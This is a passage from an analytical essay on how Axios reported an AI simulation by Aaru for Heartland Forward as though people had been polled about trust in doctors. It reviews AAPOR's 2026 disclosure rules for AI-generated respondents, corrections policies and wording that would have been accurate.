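Heartland Forward could check the figure directly by publishing the question and having a pollster put it to a random sample of adults, with the same list of answers. The results reported from the campaign's July poll don't provide this check. If real trust is close to 52.6%, confirming a majority would take the roughly 2,900 interviews calculated above. If it is close to 86%, about 300 interviews would be enough to show that the simulation was badly wrong.

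## What readers should have been told, and by whom

Axios misled its readers on 19 March, even if a poll later confirms Aaru's 52.6%, because they had good reason to think that somebody had asked people about their doctors. Aaru produced the figure, Heartland Forward published it and Axios reported it, and any of the three could have prevented the misunderstanding. There are at least three views on who should have done so and whether a clearer label would have been enough.

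### Was it the reporter's job?

The simplest view is that Axios should have told readers the poll was simulated. Heartland Forward, the sponsor, had called the method simulation-based in its launch-day press release, and a reporter has to pass on a disclosure like that. Standard advice to journalists supports this view. The Associated Press (AP) Stylebook, which many US newsrooms follow, calls for "rigorous inspection of a poll's methodology, provenance and results", in a passage reprinted in the American Press Institute's *How to report on polls and surveys*. It adds that a poll is not news merely because it exists.

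AAPOR gave similar advice when it condemned Median Strategies' invented polls, urging journalists to be careful "especially when results are novel or unexpected". But most people already assume that most people trust doctors, so the trust finding was neither novel nor unexpected, and nothing about it would have made a busy editor check it.

Axios's Arkansas story makes the newsroom look worse. The story listed "increased federal funding, Medicaid expansion and paid family leave", which is nearly the wording of Heartland Forward's press release. So Heartland Forward first described longer Medicaid coverage after a birth as "Medicaid expansion", and Axios repeated it. The reporter had probably read the release, which had a paragraph about Aaru's simulation on the same page.

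Heartland Forward did not mention AI in its press release or topline sheet. It used only the terms "simulating" and "simulation-based", although it had described Aaru's work as "AI-powered" in 2024. Pollsters also run simulations for other purposes, such as estimating turnout, so a reporter could have taken the terms to mean one of those.

### Would a clearer label have been enough?

A second view is that a label does little good if the words around it imply that real people were surveyed. Someone who reads "poll" in the title and "respondents" in the findings pictures interviews before reaching a note on method. Axios's amended story has a similar problem because it still describes what "a majority of people" think.

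A plain description of Aaru's method takes only a few words. The New Statesman (2026), a British political magazine, explained in May that Aaru "gauges the sentiments of AI-generated personas instead of real people". Readers can tell from the phrase "instead of real people" that Aaru does not interview anyone.

Others would not report such results as public opinion under any label. Weatherby and Recht called the findings "made up", and accurate labelling wouldn't answer that objection. Labels also get lost, which is a practical argument for a ban. Twelve days after the Walton interview, Axios attributed the same study to "Heartland's data". Readers also can't correct for a simulation's faults. Courtney Kennedy said that these systems can stereotype demographic groups, have trouble reflecting Republican views and understate disagreement, according to *Pew Research warns AI generated polling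 and fake respondents threaten survey accuracy* (2026).

A complete ban on reporting simulated results would go too far. Newspapers report election forecasts, which are also predictions, and most readers understand that a forecast isn't a vote. A story about campaigners using simulated voters has to describe what the simulation produced. Axios's mistake in March was to use a prediction as evidence of what the public thinks. Its own Ipsos survey was better evidence of that, so an editor who knew how Aaru worked would have had little reason to use the simulated figure.

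### What AAPOR now requires

AAPOR's members have since taken a position close to the second view. AAPOR's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), as amended in June, defines respondents as human beings. It does not count AI-generated answers as participants, whether researchers call them silicon responses, digital twins or synthetic responses, and it requires any study of public opinion that includes them to identify them as AI-made. AAPOR also says words such as "poll" and "survey" "should not be used to describe data created through artificial intelligence".

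Researchers who publish results must immediately disclose the sponsor, who did the research, and the exact wording of the questions. They must also say whether AI generated the sample, how it generated the responses, and how many responses came from humans. They have to acknowledge the limitations of any AI tools and explain whether and how people checked the output. For analysis done with AI, the relevant dates are those of the material analysed. Readers of a simulated poll could use them to see how old its information about the public is.

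AAPOR wants readers to be able to find all this easily, without having to "navigate multiple sources or links". By that standard, Heartland Forward should have put its fuller note on the simulation in the press release instead of on the linked topline sheet.

The amendment began as a routine review. In its *Call for Comments* (2026), dated 25 March, AAPOR told members that it reviews the code every five years, and asked for their views by 8 April on changes that a committee had already drafted. The Axios story probably did not prompt these changes, since it had appeared only six days before the call, hardly enough time for a committee to write and submit a full set of revisions. AAPOR also mentioned neither Axios nor Aaru in the call.

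The draft that AAPOR sent to members already reserved the words "poll" and "survey" for human answers, but it defined only "participants" as human. The final version also defines "respondents" as human, the word Heartland Forward had used for its simulated ones. AAPOR also added a rule that researchers using mixed samples must make clear "that not all participants were human". This wording is a minor slip, because the code defines participants as human, but the intention is clear.

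The draft code would have required researchers to say so if they had not used AI to collect or process data. The final code dropped this useful requirement, so if a report doesn't mention AI, the researchers may have used none or may have failed to disclose it.

AAPOR's (2026) summary for the members' vote, dated April and posted in May, is slightly looser than the code that members adopted in June. The summary says that the terms should not describe AI-generated data "alone", which would let a pollster who mixed people with simulated respondents call the result a poll. The code omits "alone" but says that "poll" implies that people are the "primary source" of the data, so the status of mixed samples is still open to argument. Heartland Forward's study had no human answers, so it does not qualify as a poll under either wording.

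The summary also promises more frequent reviews, because AI is changing too fast for a five-year cycle.

### Who the code applies to

AAPOR amended its code in June, so nobody could have broken the amendment in March. The code also applies to researchers, not newsrooms. AAPOR expects all researchers to follow it, whether or not they are members, but there is no evidence that anyone at Aaru or Heartland Forward had signed up to it.

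Aaru might reply that the code doesn't apply to it because it makes predictions and does not do opinion research. That may describe its business fairly, but then Heartland Forward should not have called the result a poll.

AI raised new questions about disclosure, but much of what was missing in March was already required. AAPOR marked its changes on the draft, and the older text already required the exact wording of questions, the dates of data collection, sample sizes and a general statement of limitations. Heartland Forward's topline sheet lacked nearly all of these.

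The code also gives the research company duties. It should tell a client who plans to publish its work what to disclose, and it should correct the client or anyone else who publicly distorts the findings. By that standard, Aaru should have objected when Heartland Forward described the simulation as "surveying" adults, and again when Axios turned trust in physicians into trust in people's "own" doctors. Aaru may have complained privately, but it does not seem to have corrected either description publicly.

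In *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, an AAPOR task force (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026) gives a shorter list than the full code, with three minimum disclosures: the tasks AI performed, the number of human respondents, and how people validated and oversaw the work. The task force sees "particularly serious" risks in using synthetic responses for anything beyond clearly labelled pretesting, pilot work or exploratory checks. It also warns against assuming that a system that performs well at one task will perform well at another. Heartland Forward made that assumption when it cited Aaru's work for film studios.

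Rothschild and colleagues say they wrote their report for people who create surveys, not for the general public, so it doesn't settle what newspaper readers should be told either.

### Four accounts of one study

The code is still useful for assessing the March documents, as long as nobody treats the result as a list of violations. The table applies eight of the code's items to the topline sheet, the press release, the item in Axios's newsletter and the amended story on Axios's website.

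| Item | Topline sheet | Press release | Original Axios item | Amended Axios story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Campaign's name, but no statement of who commissioned the study | Yes | Named in the item, but not as sponsor | Yes |
| Firm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI origin | "Simulating", without mentioning AI | "Simulation-based", without mentioning AI | No | Yes |
| Number of people questioned | No | No | No | No |
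| Question wording | No | No | No | No |
| Dates of the work | Month of publication only | Date of publication only | No | No |
| Method | Brief note on simulated individuals and the data behind them | Brief note on the population, Southern oversamples and audience segments | No | "AI simulation" only |
| Limitations | No, and claims freedom from bias | No | No | No |

The amended Axios story is the only one of the four that mentions AI. Axios left the method out in March, but later described it more directly than the organisation that commissioned the study did. This suggests that the sponsor was at fault as well as the reporter.

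None of the four gives the number of people questioned, which was zero. Readers would have learned more from that number than from any account of how Aaru builds its profiles, and they couldn't have misread it in the several ways they could misread "simulation-based polling methodology."

It would be unreasonable to expect all eight items in a newsletter. Readers of a bullet point don't need the full questionnaire, though the sponsor should have published it for anyone who wanted to check. But a journalist can fit the basics into very little space. In September, the same Axios newsletter described a survey about AI as an "online poll of 7,105 adults", and in the same sentence named NBC News and SurveyMonkey and gave a margin of error of 3.3 points.

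### A pollster that gave the numbers

The Public Sentiment Institute did better than Heartland Forward on disclosure. It listed its 114 AI agents separately from the 373 people in the methodology for its March release, which FiftyPlusOne reproduced in part, so readers could decide to ignore the result.

They could also work out how much the simulated answers might matter. Before any weighting, the published percentage is a mixture:

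*combined result = (373 × people's result + 114 × agents' result) / 487*

Suppose the combined result is 55% in favour of a policy. Support among the people could then be anywhere from 41%, if all 114 agents were in favour, to 72%, if none were. These are extreme cases, but they show that a reader who knows how many respondents were agents and how many were people still can't tell whether most of the people supported the policy. The pollster would have to publish the people's result separately, which AAPOR's code doesn't plainly require.

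The split also matters for the margin of sampling error. For a result near 50%, a simple random sample of 373 people has a margin of about 5.1 points. Counting the agents as people would reduce it to 4.4, even though no more people had responded.

Heartland Forward's study was simpler to explain because it had no human answers to separate out. One line stating that Aaru had not surveyed any people would have told readers more than the Public Sentiment Institute's two numbers did. Disclosure doesn't prove that a pollster is honest, however, and in August the institute admitted to changing some respondents' answers in Florida.

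### What newsrooms have promised

Axios's public commitments on AI concern how its own staff use it. *Our promises to you* (Axios, 2021) told readers that a real person would write or produce every item and that Axios would publish "NO AI-written stories". Axios also took responsibility for all content on its public platforms. On 20 March 2026, the day after the Walton interview, chief executive Jim VandeHei told staff in a memo that the company's AI work "falls exclusively outside of the journalism itself" and that everything it publishes needs "a human touch". Axios (2026) published the memo in April.

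The Walton interview seems to have met those standards, since Mike Allen interviewed Walton by phone and the newsletter credits two human editors. But the simulated opinion came through a source, and neither the promises nor the memo covers that. A rule for this situation would have to concern evidence, such as requiring reporters to check whether anyone answered the questions before reporting what people think.

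Neither document has a rule on polls or corrections. On its help page, Axios gives an email address for editorial questions but doesn't explain when or how it corrects a story. It may well have unpublished internal standards.

The clearest rules on simulated polls come from sites that average polls, such as Decision Desk HQ and FiftyPlusOne, because they have to decide every week what counts as a poll. General newsrooms have mostly written broader guidance on AI. The AP expanded its Stylebook's chapter on AI in May. Roush (2026), in *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry*, reports that a new entry on the term "AI agent" advises writers to explain what the technology is being used for. FiftyPlusOne called Aaru's simulated respondents "agents". A reporter who used that word and followed the AP's advice would have to explain that the agents stand in for people.

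News organisations have sometimes done more than add a note. Pew Research Center points out that some have had to retract stories based on opt-in polls, which anyone can join, after careless or dishonest respondents produced false conclusions. A full retraction would have been excessive here, because the interview was mostly about other things and most people do trust their own doctors. Axios could instead have removed the bullet point and explained why.

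### Should newsletter readers have got a correction?

Axios apparently added its editor's note only to the web story, where people who had already read the item by email were unlikely to see it.

The *Corrections policy* of The Dispatch, a US political site, calls for newsletter errors to be noted in the next edition of the same newsletter. AAPOR similarly says researchers should correct public distortions in a forum "as similar as possible" to the one where the distortion appeared, which for an email means another email.

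Other publishers clarify articles as well as correcting factual errors, which matters because Axios could reply that it had made no error. Aaru did produce the findings, and the note says only that Axios had "updated" the story. Poynter (2016), a US journalism institute, accepts that accurate articles can need clarifying, and bases the prominence of the clarification on how much it affects the original. ScienceAlert's *Corrections policy* promises a timestamped note for any substantial clarification. A clarification about whether anyone had answered the questions is surely substantial. The phrase "their own doctors" was also a factual error about what Heartland Forward had published, and Axios has not corrected it in either version.

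A better objection is that newsletters would become unreadable if editors returned to every loosely described poll. Leaving out a sample size isn't worth a note the next morning. Leaving out that there was no sample of people is a much bigger omission, and Axios could have put it right briefly:

> Thursday's item on Olivia Walton cited findings by Aaru about trust in doctors and nurses. Aaru produced them for Heartland Forward with an AI simulation and did not survey any people. Heartland Forward's results do not mention people's own doctors.

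That is 40 words, in a newsletter that had run to 1,577.

### A sentence that would have been accurate

The sentence in the newsletter, including its quotation, was 25 words long. An accurate one needs only six more:

> Aaru ran an AI simulation for Heartland Forward without questioning anyone. The simulation predicts that 53% of US adults would say they trust physicians as messengers on maternal health, and 52% would say they trust nurses.

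Replacing "New findings by Aaru" with "An AI simulation" lets the reader know what kind of evidence this is before seeing the result. In the amended story, "AI simulation" describes the firm, which could also have carried out an ordinary survey. "For Heartland Forward" shows that the organisation behind the campaign had commissioned the evidence for it. "Without questioning anyone" rules out a hybrid of interviews and AI, and because it is in the same sentence as the claim, the claim can't easily be copied without it.

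"Show" becomes "predicts", and "trust" becomes "would say they trust", because Aaru had estimated how people would answer if asked. "US adults" replaces "people" because that is the population in the press release, although Heartland Forward hasn't explained whether or how Aaru weighted the extra Southern respondents in the national total.

The percentages replace "a majority" so that readers can see how narrow the majorities were. Whole numbers are enough, since a decimal place suggests a precision that nobody has demonstrated for this simulation. Separate figures are also clearer, because "A majority of people trust their own doctors and nurses" sounds as if most people trust both. If 52.6% trust one and 52.1% trust the other, the share of simulated respondents who trust both could be anywhere from 4.7%, with the least possible overlap, to 52.1%.

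I changed "their own doctors" to "physicians" and added "as messengers on maternal health" to restore the subject. "Messengers" is campaign jargon, but without the wording of Aaru's question, any plainer word would be a guess at what the simulated respondents were judging.

The quotation about "state-level channels" is gone because Axios named no source for it. If Axios has one, it could restore the quotation and name the source.
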